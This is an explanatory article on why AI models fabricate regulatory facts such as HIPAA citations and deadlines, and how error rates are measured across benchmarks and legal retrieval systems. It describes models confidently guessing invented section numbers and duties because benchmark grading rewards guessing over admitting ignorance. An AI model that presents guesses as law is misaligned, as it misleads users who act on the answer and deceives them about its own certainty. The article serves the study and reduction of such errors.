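# Reducing fabricated facts in AI answers to high-stakes regulatory questions

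## What counts as a fabricated fact in a regulatory answer

A fabricated fact is a specific statement in an AI answer, such as a section number, a deadline, a duty or a quotation, that no real source supports. Researchers usually call it a hallucination. In regulatory work, people tend to act on the answer. Suppose a clinic manager asks an AI assistant how soon she must tell patients about a data leak, and the assistant returns a number of days and a citation. The clinic breaks the law if the number is too large, or spends money needlessly if the duty does not exist. The law firm Holland & Hart puts civil penalties under HIPAA, the US law on health information, at up to $50,000 a violation before inflation adjustments, with annual caps that reach about $2 million (*AI Chatbots and HIPAA*, 2026).

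### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model, the program underneath an AI assistant, writes by predicting one word or word fragment after another. Training on a very large body of text sets the numerical weights behind those predictions. When the model answers "from memory", it uses only these weights, which hold a compressed trace of the many pages that quoted, summarised or misquoted the regulations, and it has no copy of the regulations to check. It produces correct section numbers and plausible but wrong ones by the same process.

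In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question, either in shared words or in meaning. The model receives these passages with the question and writes its answer from them. The answer can still contain errors, because the retriever may miss the governing passage or the model may add something the passage does not contain. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) point out in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* that the two steps can also fail in combination, which makes a bad RAG answer harder to diagnose than a bad answer from a model alone.

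### Layers of regulation and stages of a rule

Whether a source supports a statement about the law depends on the kind of source. In the United States, the top layer is the statute, which Congress enacts. Congress often leaves the detail to an agency, which supplies it in regulations, also called rules. The Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) collects these in numbered units called provisions. For example, 45 CFR 164.312 is section 164.312 of title 45. A valid regulation of this kind has the force of law. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, from the Congressional Research Service, quotes a 1987 appeals court decision under which such a rule binds everyone, including judges, just as an act of Congress does.

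Agency guidance, such as answers to common questions, fact sheets and policy statements, is the layer below the regulation. An agency may use guidance to explain how it reads a regulation, but according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) it may not use guidance to impose new requirements. Guidance therefore does not legally bind the public, as the Department of Transportation's *Background on Guidance* states. The lowest layer is commentary by law firms, consultants and the trade press, which binds nobody and goes out of date without notice.

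Official guidance can misstate the rule it explains. The *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule*, from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives the 2003 Security Rule the formal title of a different regulation, the Privacy Rule. An assistant that copied that title would be wrong even though it repeated a real source accurately. HHS allows for such errors with a notice that the Security Rule governs wherever the summary conflicts with it.

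A text's legal status, meaning its stage in the rulemaking process, matters as much as its layer. It may be proposed, final but not yet binding, in force, or repealed. An agency normally begins by publishing a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and inviting comments, typically for 30 to 60 days. It may then change or drop the proposal. If it goes ahead, it publishes a final rule, which amends the CFR from an effective date, generally at least 30 days after publication, or at least 60 for major rules. A final rule may also set a compliance date, the day by which regulated organisations must meet the new requirements. Afterwards the agency can amend or revoke the rule through the same procedure, Congress can disapprove it, and a court can set it aside.

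HHS proposed the Security Rule on 12 August 1998, received about 2,350 comments, and published the final version on 20 February 2003. CMS's *Health Insurance Reform Security Standards* (2003), the Federal Register document from the HHS agency that runs Medicare, set an effective date of 21 April 2003 and a compliance date of 21 April 2005, with an extra year for small health plans. For two years, the rule was law but most organisations under it did not yet have to comply. The codified text gives the compliance date as 20 April 2005, a day earlier. It appears as *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the Code. Both compliance dates come from official sources, so neither is a fabrication, though a careful answer would follow the codified text.

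### HIPAA in brief

HIPAA is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. HHS has issued a Privacy Rule, a Security Rule and a Breach Notification Rule under HIPAA and the HITECH Act, which amended it in 2009. The rules bind "covered entities", which are health plans, health care clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats), and providers who send health information electronically in certain standard transactions such as billing. Many of their requirements also bind "business associates", the contractors who handle patient data for a covered entity.

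Protected health information is, roughly, information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person. The Security Rule applies only to electronic protected health information (ePHI), meaning protected health information that is stored or sent electronically. It does not cover a paper chart, but the Privacy and Breach Notification Rules do.

The Security Rule consists of standards, which every regulated organisation must meet, and under most of them "implementation specifications", which are more detailed instructions. The Rule marks each specification as "required" or "addressable". Required means what it appears to mean. Addressable is a term of art, and a trap. CMS introduced it in 2003 after many commenters objected that 69 mandatory features would burden organisations too heavily. Encryption of stored ePHI, at 45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(iv), is addressable, and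 an organisation has to work through it in order:

1. It assesses whether encryption is a reasonable and appropriate safeguard in its own environment.
2. If so, it must encrypt.
3. If not, it must document why, and adopt an equivalent alternative where one is reasonable and appropriate.

CMS also allowed an organisation to adopt neither the specification nor a substitute, provided it can still meet the standard and records how. In its guidance *Is the use of encryption mandatory in the Security Rule?*, HHS answers "No" and then explains these conditions. An assistant that repeats only the "No" misinforms its user. People make this mistake too. In *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Updates*, the law firm Faegre Drinker notes that the HHS office enforcing the Rule has found many covered entities reading "addressable" as "optional".

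### The ways an answer goes wrong

The crudest error is citing a provision that does not exist. For example, an assistant might tell a hospital that 45 CFR 164.313 requires it to test its backup tapes every 30 days. The Security Rule skips from section 164.312 to section 164.314, which a reader can confirm in the eCFR in seconds.

A fabricated fact takes longer to catch when the answer cites a real provision that does not contain it. For example, an answer might say, "HIPAA requires a risk analysis every year (45 CFR 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(A))." The cited provision does require a risk analysis, which it describes as an "accurate and thorough assessment" of risks to ePHI, but it sets no interval. Yearly analysis may be sensible practice, but the assistant has presented it as a legal duty, with a citation that appears to prove it.

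Some answers report real text but give it the wrong legal status. In *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), HHS proposed a broad revision of the Security Rule. HHS says the revision would require multi-factor authentication and encryption, each with limited exceptions, and would make nearly all addressable specifications required. The revision was still a proposal in November 2026, so an assistant that presents these as current requirements is wrong. A checker who confirms only that the cited section exists can miss this error. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the EHR Association, a trade group for electronic health record vendors, places the proposed encryption standard at 164.312(b), which covers audit controls in the current rule.

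An answer can also state law that has since been superseded. In 2003 the Security Rule reached business associates only through their contracts with covered entities. Since the HITECH Act they have been directly liable, so an answer that tells a billing company it is accountable only to its client is out of date. An answer can also be out of date because it calls a final rule a proposal. In November 2026 HHS finalised a 15-day deadline for giving patients access to their records, as Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. Alder (2026), in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, dates the original proposal to nearly six years earlier, and a great deal of text from those years describes the change as pending.

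An answer can also use law from the wrong jurisdiction. Asked about a breach at a US clinic, an assistant might reply that the clinic has 72 hours to notify the authorities. That deadline comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Under HIPAA, the clinic must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery. If the breach affects 500 or more people, it must also notify HHS within 60 days. A good answer may need to cite more than one legal system, because stricter state privacy law can apply on top of HIPAA. But it is an error to attribute a duty to a law that does not contain it, or to apply a law to someone it does not cover.

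The last error starts with a user's false-premise question, which assumes a rule or fact that does not exist. An example is "How long does HIPAA give my gym to tell members that someone leaked their weigh-in records?" A gym has no HIPAA duties unless it belongs to one of the covered categories or handles data for an organisation that does. HHS explains in *Who must comply with HIPAA privacy standards?* that the law gives it no authority over other types of private business. Yet an assistant can reply "60 days, under 45 CFR 164.404". The provision is real and the deadline is accurate, but the answer is wrong. Checking the citation against its source will not reveal the error, which comes from the question's assumption that HIPAA covers the gym.

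### Disagreement, missing support and contradiction

An answer can be disputed without containing a fabricated fact. Two competent lawyers could disagree about whether a two-doctor practice must encrypt laptops that never leave a locked office, because the Rule makes the answer depend on the practice's size, its technical capabilities, the cost of the measure and the risk to the data. Holland & Hart's note contains many such judgments, including that an AI-written clinical summary "likely" falls under the patient's right of access once a provider saves it in the record and uses it for decisions. An assistant may fairly repeat that judgment, but if it drops the "likely" and cites the regulation instead of the firm, it presents a lawyer's opinion as a rule.

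The line between fabrication and interpretation is not always sharp. "HIPAA requires encryption" is false as a general description of the Rule, but "HIPAA requires this hospital to encrypt" is true for a large hospital whose own assessment finds encryption reasonable and appropriate. An answer is a fabrication if it presents its conclusion as the text of the regulation instead of showing how the conclusion follows from that text.

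Evaluators also distinguish claims that the evidence fails to support from claims that it contradicts. A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that someone can check on its own. For example, the risk analysis provision does not support the claim that an organisation must repeat the analysis every year, because it does not specify a frequency. It contradicts the claim that risk analysis is addressable, because it is marked "Required". Das and colleagues count both kinds of claim as hallucinations in their main measure, but only contradicted claims in a stricter measure.

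Contradiction is usually more serious than lack of support, and easier to establish, because a single passage is enough to show it. Whether a claim is unsupported depends on the evidence it is checked against. If a system has retrieved only section 164.312, the claim that an organisation must keep its security documentation for six years will look unsupported, even though section 164.316 requires this. Someone has to look beyond the retrieved passages before calling such a claim fabricated.

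### Two error rates

Once evaluators have split answers into claims and checked each one, they can report the result in two ways. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted. The answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one such claim. The two rates can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same system on the same questions, so a percentage is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which rate it is.

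The link between them is simple if errors are independent. Let each claim fail with probability p. The chance that one claim holds is 1 − p, the chance that all n claims in an answer hold is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the GDPR tests by Das and colleagues, one system had an average claim-level error rate of 1.5% and wrote 17.9 claims per answer on average. The formula puts the chance of at least one error in an answer at 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24%. At the same error rate, that chance rises from about 7% for an answer with five claims to about 45% for one with forty. Shorter answers are safer by this measure, but an assistant can shorten an answer by leaving out a duty the user needed to know about.

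The observed answer-level rate was 20.1%, or 30 of 149 answers. It was below 24% because the errors clustered. Of the 30 faulty answers, 15 contained one bad claim, 11 contained two, three contained three and one contained five, for a total of 51. If those 51 bad claims had been scattered at random over the 149 answers, about 43 answers would have been faulty instead of 30.

(The random scatter implies 29%, not 24%. The published 1.5% appears to be an average of each answer's own error share, which gives a short answer as much weight as a long one. Pooling all the claims gives roughly 1.9%, and the formula then returns 29% as well. The clustering is therefore somewhat stronger than the gap between 24% and 20.1% suggests.)

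We should expect some clustering of errors, because longer answers have more room for them and the claims within an answer share a question and a set of retrieved passages. If the retriever fetched the wrong section, or the model accepted a false premise, several claims are likely to be wrong together. In the extreme case, if every answer were either entirely right or entirely wrong and all were the same length, the two rates would be equal.

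Assuming that errors in claims are independent is still useful for judging how good a system would have to be. For answers of 17.9 claims, keeping the answer-level rate to 1% would require a claim-level rate of about 0.06%, or one bad claim in roughly 1,800.

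## Why language models invent regulatory details

Language models invent section numbers and deadlines partly because of how developers train and test them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a widely discussed account of both causes. The same four researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, published a revised version with new experiments in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

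### Errors from error-free text

Training starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns next-word prediction. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them plausible errors picked at random. A model gives every statement a probability, so anyone can use it to sort the pile by treating statements above a certain probability as true and the rest as errors. The proof ties the two tasks together:

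error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − two correction terms.

The first correction is small if there are far more wrong answers than right ones. The second is small if the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, which is what pretraining aims for. So a model that cannot tell true from false statements of a given kind will also write false statements of that kind.

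Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows rules they can learn. A private person's birthday is arbitrary, so if it isn't in the training text, a model has no basis for choosing the right date over the 364 wrong ones. For arbitrary facts like this, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

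The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many are missing altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a net are the only ones of their species, about a fifth of the next catch will belong to species the collector has not yet seen.

The theorem covers a model straight after pretraining, and a system can still avoid the errors by declining to answer. The theorem also doesn't explain why models are notorious for inventing references, since most books and articles are mentioned many times and few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores a list of titles less reliably than a database does. That explanation probably fits errors about a famous provision such as 45 CFR 164.312, which many web pages cite, while the theorem better fits errors about obscure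 provisions.

### Grading that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to stop it from stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that this only partly works because the benchmarks developers compete on reward guessing. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave "I don't know" partial credit, but possibly less than it would give a fair answer containing invented facts.

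If a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Any guess with a chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know." For example, the HIPAA Security Rule has nine sections. If a model can identify a duty as part of the Rule but has no basis for choosing a section, naming one at random earns 0.11 points on average.

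Kalai and colleagues would have each question state a confidence threshold t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The 2025 version misprints the 3 as a 2.) With the 9-point penalty, naming one of the nine sections at random loses 7.9 points on average. Even a model that is 80% sure of a deadline should decline to answer, because its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

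A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much guessing affects error rates. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first. But when the instructions told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so the main difference between them in the first test was how often they guessed.

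The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors for all four models but also lowered their accuracy, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini. A developer aiming for accuracy would therefore leave the safeguard out. When each question came with a stated one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised all four models' scores.

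### Whether models respond to a penalty

A rebuttal, *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), argues that no scoring scheme can remove fabrication because it comes from the transformer, the design behind current language models, and that the remedy must therefore be an external system that holds the truth. Kalai and colleagues had already countered the general claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". That program avoids fabrication, but it does not show that a language model can learn when to decline. The dispute matters less for regulatory work because both sides accept that looking facts up helps. Kalai and colleagues add that scoring still rewards a model for guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

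The four models tested on SimpleQA declined more often when wrong answers carried larger penalties, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, without the safeguard, all of them scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Other tests found almost no response to penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models mathematics, medical and science questions with stated penalties of up to 100 points. At 100 points, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 99%. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that adding an instruction to use confidence to avoid the penalty made almost no difference.

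Even when a model declines more questions, it may be reacting to the wording of the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia. With the confidence threshold for answering set at 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen. These models are much smaller than those behind commercial assistants, so the numbers may not apply to them, but the result is a reason to distrust any product marketed on how often it declines to answer.

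Penalties for wrong answers have more effect in training than in a prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on hard mathematics problems, giving one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a deduction for an error. Raising the deduction from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then declined 34% of the problems. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a deduction of 20 declined every one. A single model trained to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt did so only weakly, although *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports finer control with another training method.

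This fits the view that models guess because of what developers reward, which is discouraging for users who hope to stop the guessing by adding a line to the prompt. A penalty is also only an incentive. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that it does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right.

### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

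A model can give a wrong answer even when it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without step-by-step reasoning.

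Recall was worst for obscure facts. The leading models had stored nearly as many of these as popular facts, but their recall of them was often more than 25 percentage points lower. Models also struggled with reverse questions, which ask for whatever the source mentioned first, even though they could pick the right answer from a list. So a model can have a fact in its training text and its weights and still get it wrong. Wikipedia is probably an easy case, because developers tend to favour it as training material, so it isn't safe to assume that a model has stored 95% of the Code of Federal Regulations.

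Models have some information about whether their answers are right. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its own earlier answer was correct, and adjusted the resulting probabilities using questions with known answers. The adjusted probability was above 0.5 for 46% of answers, and 71% of those were right, compared with 35% to 61% when the models had to answer every question. But the adjustment did not transfer reliably. When Moon fitted it to one trivia collection and applied it to another with a threshold of 0.75, the models scored worse than if they had declined every question. A confidence score tuned on general knowledge could be misleading for tax law in the same way.

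Some studies look inside the model instead. Moon notes that Orgad and colleagues found in 2025 that hidden states, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, carry extra information about errors. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines whether internal confidence affects the decision to answer. According to Moon, confidence predicted when models declined to answer, and in one model it was a cause of declining. A model may therefore give an answer even when its hidden states contain signs that the answer is wrong.

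### What makes regulatory text easy to invent

These experiments used trivia, mathematics and encyclopedia facts, so applying their results to regulations is an inference. Measured effects support some of these inferences.

A model can learn the format of HIPAA citations, such as 45 CFR 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(A), in the same way that it learns spelling. The duty each citation refers to is closer to a person's birthday, an arbitrary fact that the model can't infer from the format. An invented citation can therefore look as convincing as a real one. The closest measured case is the invented book and article references that Kalai and colleagues discuss.

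The direction of the question may add to the difficulty. The Code gives the section number first and then the duty, but a user usually describes the duty and wants the number. Commentary often gives the number after the duty, so the training text contains both orders and the effect may be weaker than on Wikipedia.

Many neighbouring provisions also differ by only one number or exception. For example, a clinic has 60 days to notify HHS of a breach, counted from discovery if the breach affects 500 or more people and from the end of the calendar year if it affects fewer. A model could plausibly attach the wrong starting point to the right number, but that is a guess about the mechanism, not a measured result.

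Training text contains both old and new law. If a model was trained before HHS finalised the 15-day access deadline, its training text could have included that deadline only as a proposal, among many more pages that gave the older 30 days. Theory offers little help here. *Innovation* (2026) observes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala counts anything the source documents can contain as a fact. By that definition, a model that repeats a repealed deadline has not hallucinated. The later papers separate true statements from false ones but assume that the training text has no errors, which for law would mean no out-of-date pages.

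There is almost certainly more commentary on the Security Rule than official text. The rule takes up a few pages of the Code of Federal Regulations, while law firms, software vendors and consultants have written about it for more than twenty years. Much of this commentary is shorthand, such as "HIPAA requires a yearly risk analysis". Kalai and colleagues note that models copy errors from their training data, and next-word prediction will favour the shorthand if it is more common than the rule's own wording. Few people write about obscure provisions, however, and models recall obscure facts worst.

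Finally, users expect a citation. In Moon's tests, asking for a short reply cut the share of declined questions from 20% to 9%. Asking for "the exact section and deadline" may have a similar effect, because a reply without a number looks like a failure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer. For example, "How many months does HIPAA allow between risk analyses?" has no answer because HIPAA doesn't set a number.

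### What larger models and longer reasoning change

Calderon and colleagues found that larger models mainly stored more facts and were not necessarily better at recalling them. Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, did improve recall, recovering 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

Part of the gain from reasoning comes from extra computation alone. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of hard factual questions still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Most of the remaining gain came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. These facts can be false. The researchers checked them by web search and found that reasoning containing an invented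 fact was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. For instance, an assistant that wrote early in its reasoning that HIPAA covers gyms would probably go on to give a gym a deadline that does not apply to it.

Reasoning can also make a correct answer wrong. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports that reasoning corrected some of Qwen3 models' wrong answers to trivia questions but overturned some of the right ones. The paper's explanation is that longer thinking creates no new evidence. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), reasoning helped models find invented passages in a text but made them less likely to say they were uncertain.

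Whether extended reasoning reduces errors also depends on the type of task. *HalluWorld* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with and without it. When the answer was in the material supplied, reasoning cut Sonnet's error rate from 2.8% to 1.1% and Opus's from 3.7% to 1.7%. When the models had to work out what would happen next, reasoning raised Sonnet's error rate from 19.7% to 24.0% and Opus's from 20.1% to 25.2%. Reasoning may likewise help an assistant read a provision it has in front of it and help less with working out how several provisions interact, although the analogy is loose because a legal argument is not a simulation.

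Language models are particularly prone to inventing details about things that do not exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that reasoning models did this more than other models. The reasoning models did better when asked only whether the thing exists, and considerably worse on other kinds of prompt. An assistant might therefore deny that 45 CFR 164.313 exists if asked directly, but invent requirements for it when a user assumes it exists. Allowing more reasoning did not raise the fabrication rate, so the length of the reasoning alone cannot explain why reasoning models fabricated more.

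Language models may invent regulatory details partly because of what developers reward during training. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) measured what share of the claims in the reasoning of one family of chemistry models were fabricated at successive stages of training. The original model fabricated 34.7% of them, and training on worked examples reduced this to 22.1%. Further training that rewarded only the final answer left the figure at 22.6%. It fell to 4.3% once the reward also depended on whether the claims in the reasoning were grounded.

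## How the risk differs between fields of regulation

Published error rates are a poor basis for ranking fields of regulation, because most studies use their own questions, models and definition of an error. Two tests can give very different rates even for a single model. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's stated hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours. In the same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put the model's rate at 51%. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's figure went from 12.2% to 9.4%, while Artificial Analysis measured 92%. Both sources show a lower rate for the newer model, but Artificial Analysis's rates are roughly 10 to 25 times OpenAI's revised figures.

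Tests in different fields also use different tasks. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), which reviews earlier benchmarks in health, finance and law, notes that a medical benchmark by Pal and colleagues put the true information in the prompt, so it did not test what the model knew. Finance benchmarks cover numerical reasoning and long answers, but few check whether a model gets its facts right unaided. If a medical test reports 10% errors and a finance test 30%, the gap may come entirely from the difference in tasks. A useful comparison uses the same test format in each field, though the questions in one field may still be harder.

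### One test across six subjects

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark behind Artificial Analysis' figures, is the broadest attempt at a common test. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six subjects: law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and removed ambiguous ones. The researchers also tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard. Models answer without search or documents, after being told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

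In most subjects, the benchmark excludes questions that depend on the layout of a particular source, but it allows them in law because legal work requires section numbers. The grading model accepts small differences in quantities but requires section numbers to match exactly, so it would mark 164.310 wrong if the correct section were 164.312. However, the benchmark's legal questions cover much more than regulation. One sample question is about which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

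The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined).

The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. In the first results, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all the questions (81% of the remaining 61%). Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% but got only 16% right. It was wrong on about 22% of the questions, and declined or only partly answered the other 62%.

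In Jackson and colleagues' comparison, the model with the best net score (right answers minus wrong ones) differed by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, Grok 4 in health and GPT-5.1 in business. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the result is still a reason to test an assistant in the field where it will be used.

These scores do not show whether law is riskier than health, because the published chart rescales them within each subject. The best model in an easy subject therefore looks the same as the best model in a hard one. Even a gap in the raw scores would be hard to interpret, since it would partly reflect how difficult the agent made each set of questions. A company also cannot easily compare the subjects itself. Jackson and colleagues released 600 of the questions, about 14 for each topic, and warn that this sample is too small for reliable results by subject.

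In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, removing the questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page shows the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports far higher rates for two OpenAI models at maximum effort, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, but it was measured on a different set of questions, so the comparison does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more.

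Claude Fable 5.2's results show why a buyer needs more than the hallucination rate. At maximum effort it had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which together imply that it was wrong on about 12% of all the questions. That is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57%. When Fable doesn't get a question right, it therefore gives a wrong answer instead of declining about as often as GPT-6.2 Astra does, but its high accuracy keeps its wrong answers fairly rare. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort was wrong on at most 4% of all the questions, but it also got fewer right than Fable. Carbon may be the safer choice for a compliance officer who can look up whatever the assistant declines to answer.

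However, a low rate alone is not enough. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, probably because it declines to answer most questions.

### The same systems on two bodies of law

AA-Omniscience tests memory, while many regulatory assistants search a collection of documents before answering. Das and colleagues compared eight such systems on 149 English questions about the GDPR and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code. Each system paired one of two retrievers with one of four models. The retriever BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and E5 ranks them by similarity of meaning. The table gives the study's answer-level and claim-level rates.

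| Retriever and model | GDPR, answers | GDPR, claims | Civil code, answers | Civil code, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 4.6% | 45.8% | 17.9% |
| BM25, Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 3.4% | 41.1% | 16.4% |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 30.9% | 2.9% | 15.5% | 4.1% |
| BM25, GPT-5 | 20.1% | 1.5% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| E5, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3% | 9.5% | 32.1% | 11.2% |
| E5, Mixtral-8x7B | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% | 4.7% |
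| E5, GPT-4 | 20.1% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 36.2% | 5.6% | 22.0% | 4.9% |

Which law is riskier depends on whether errors are measured per answer or per claim. The share of answers with at least one error was higher on the GDPR for six of the eight systems. The share of claims that were wrong was higher on the civil code for five systems, higher on the GDPR for two, and tied for one. The results differ because every system wrote longer answers about the GDPR. BM25 with GPT-5 averaged 17.9 claims per answer on the GDPR and 7.5 on the civil code. If errors are independent, a claim-level error rate of 1.2% over 7.5 claims gives at least one error in 8.7% of answers, close to the 8.3% observed. So most of the gap between that system's answer-level rates, 20.1% on the GDPR and 8.3% on the civil code, comes from answer length rather than the law.

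Error rates varied more between systems than between the two laws. On average, 28% of answers about the GDPR and 24% of those about the civil code contained an error. The best and worst systems differed by 28 percentage points on the GDPR and by more than 37 on the civil code. On the GDPR, replacing the BM25 retriever with E5 cut GPT-4's share of answers with an error from 30.9% to 20.1% but raised GPT-5's from 20.1% to 36.2%. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so these patterns are more useful than the exact error rates.

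Das and colleagues then checked six of the systems on 142 new questions from an outside legal expert, half on each law. They conclude that the main trends held, and GPT-4 did make fewer errors than Llama on the new questions, whichever retriever it used. But the rates for some individual systems changed a lot. The answer-level rate for BM25 with GPT-5, originally the best system on the civil code, rose there from 8.3% to 33.8%, the same as that of E5 with the much weaker Llama model. A buyer relying on the original test would have greatly underestimated the GPT-5 system's error rate. On the GDPR, the rate for E5 with GPT-4 fell from 20.1% to 4.2%.

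The measurements also have a problem. The paper's "strict" rate leaves out claims that are merely unsupported, so it should never exceed the main rate. Yet it does in 5 of the 16 answer-level results on the original questions and in 5 of the 12 on the expert's questions. For E5 with GPT-4 on the expert's GDPR questions, the strict rate is 18.3% and the main rate is 4.2%. The paper credits the two measures to different earlier work, so they may compare claims with different texts.

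The main rate rose from 8.3% to 33.8%, but by the strict measure the same system went only from 16.6% to 19.7%. The system may therefore have deteriorated much less than the main rate indicates, and performed much worse to begin with. Until someone reconciles the two measures, 8.3% is a poor estimate of how often the system misstates the civil code.

#### Experts, officials and citizens

Das and colleagues also grouped the original questions by type of user: legal experts, civil officers (officials concerned with compliance) and citizens. They report that experts' questions generally led to fewer errors, possibly because precise wording leaves less room for unsupported inference.

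Their figures support this mainly for weaker models with word-matching search. On the civil code, Llama with BM25 made errors in 26.2% of answers to experts, 72.4% of those to officials and 80.0% of those to citizens. Citizens may not use the code's vocabulary, so BM25, which matches words, could easily fetch the wrong articles for them. With E5, which matches meaning, Llama's error rate for citizens was 22.9%. GPT-5 with BM25 showed the opposite pattern, with errors in 11.7% of answers to experts and 2.9% of those to citizens.

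Citizens' questions had a lower answer-level rate than experts' questions in 12 of the 16 combinations of system and law. Some of the groups are small, with only 20 citizens' questions on the GDPR. Citizens also mostly asked for plain facts, such as the age at which a child can consent to the use of personal data, while experts asked how provisions apply in more complex situations. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the asker from that of the type of question.

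### HIPAA and Korean research-funding rules

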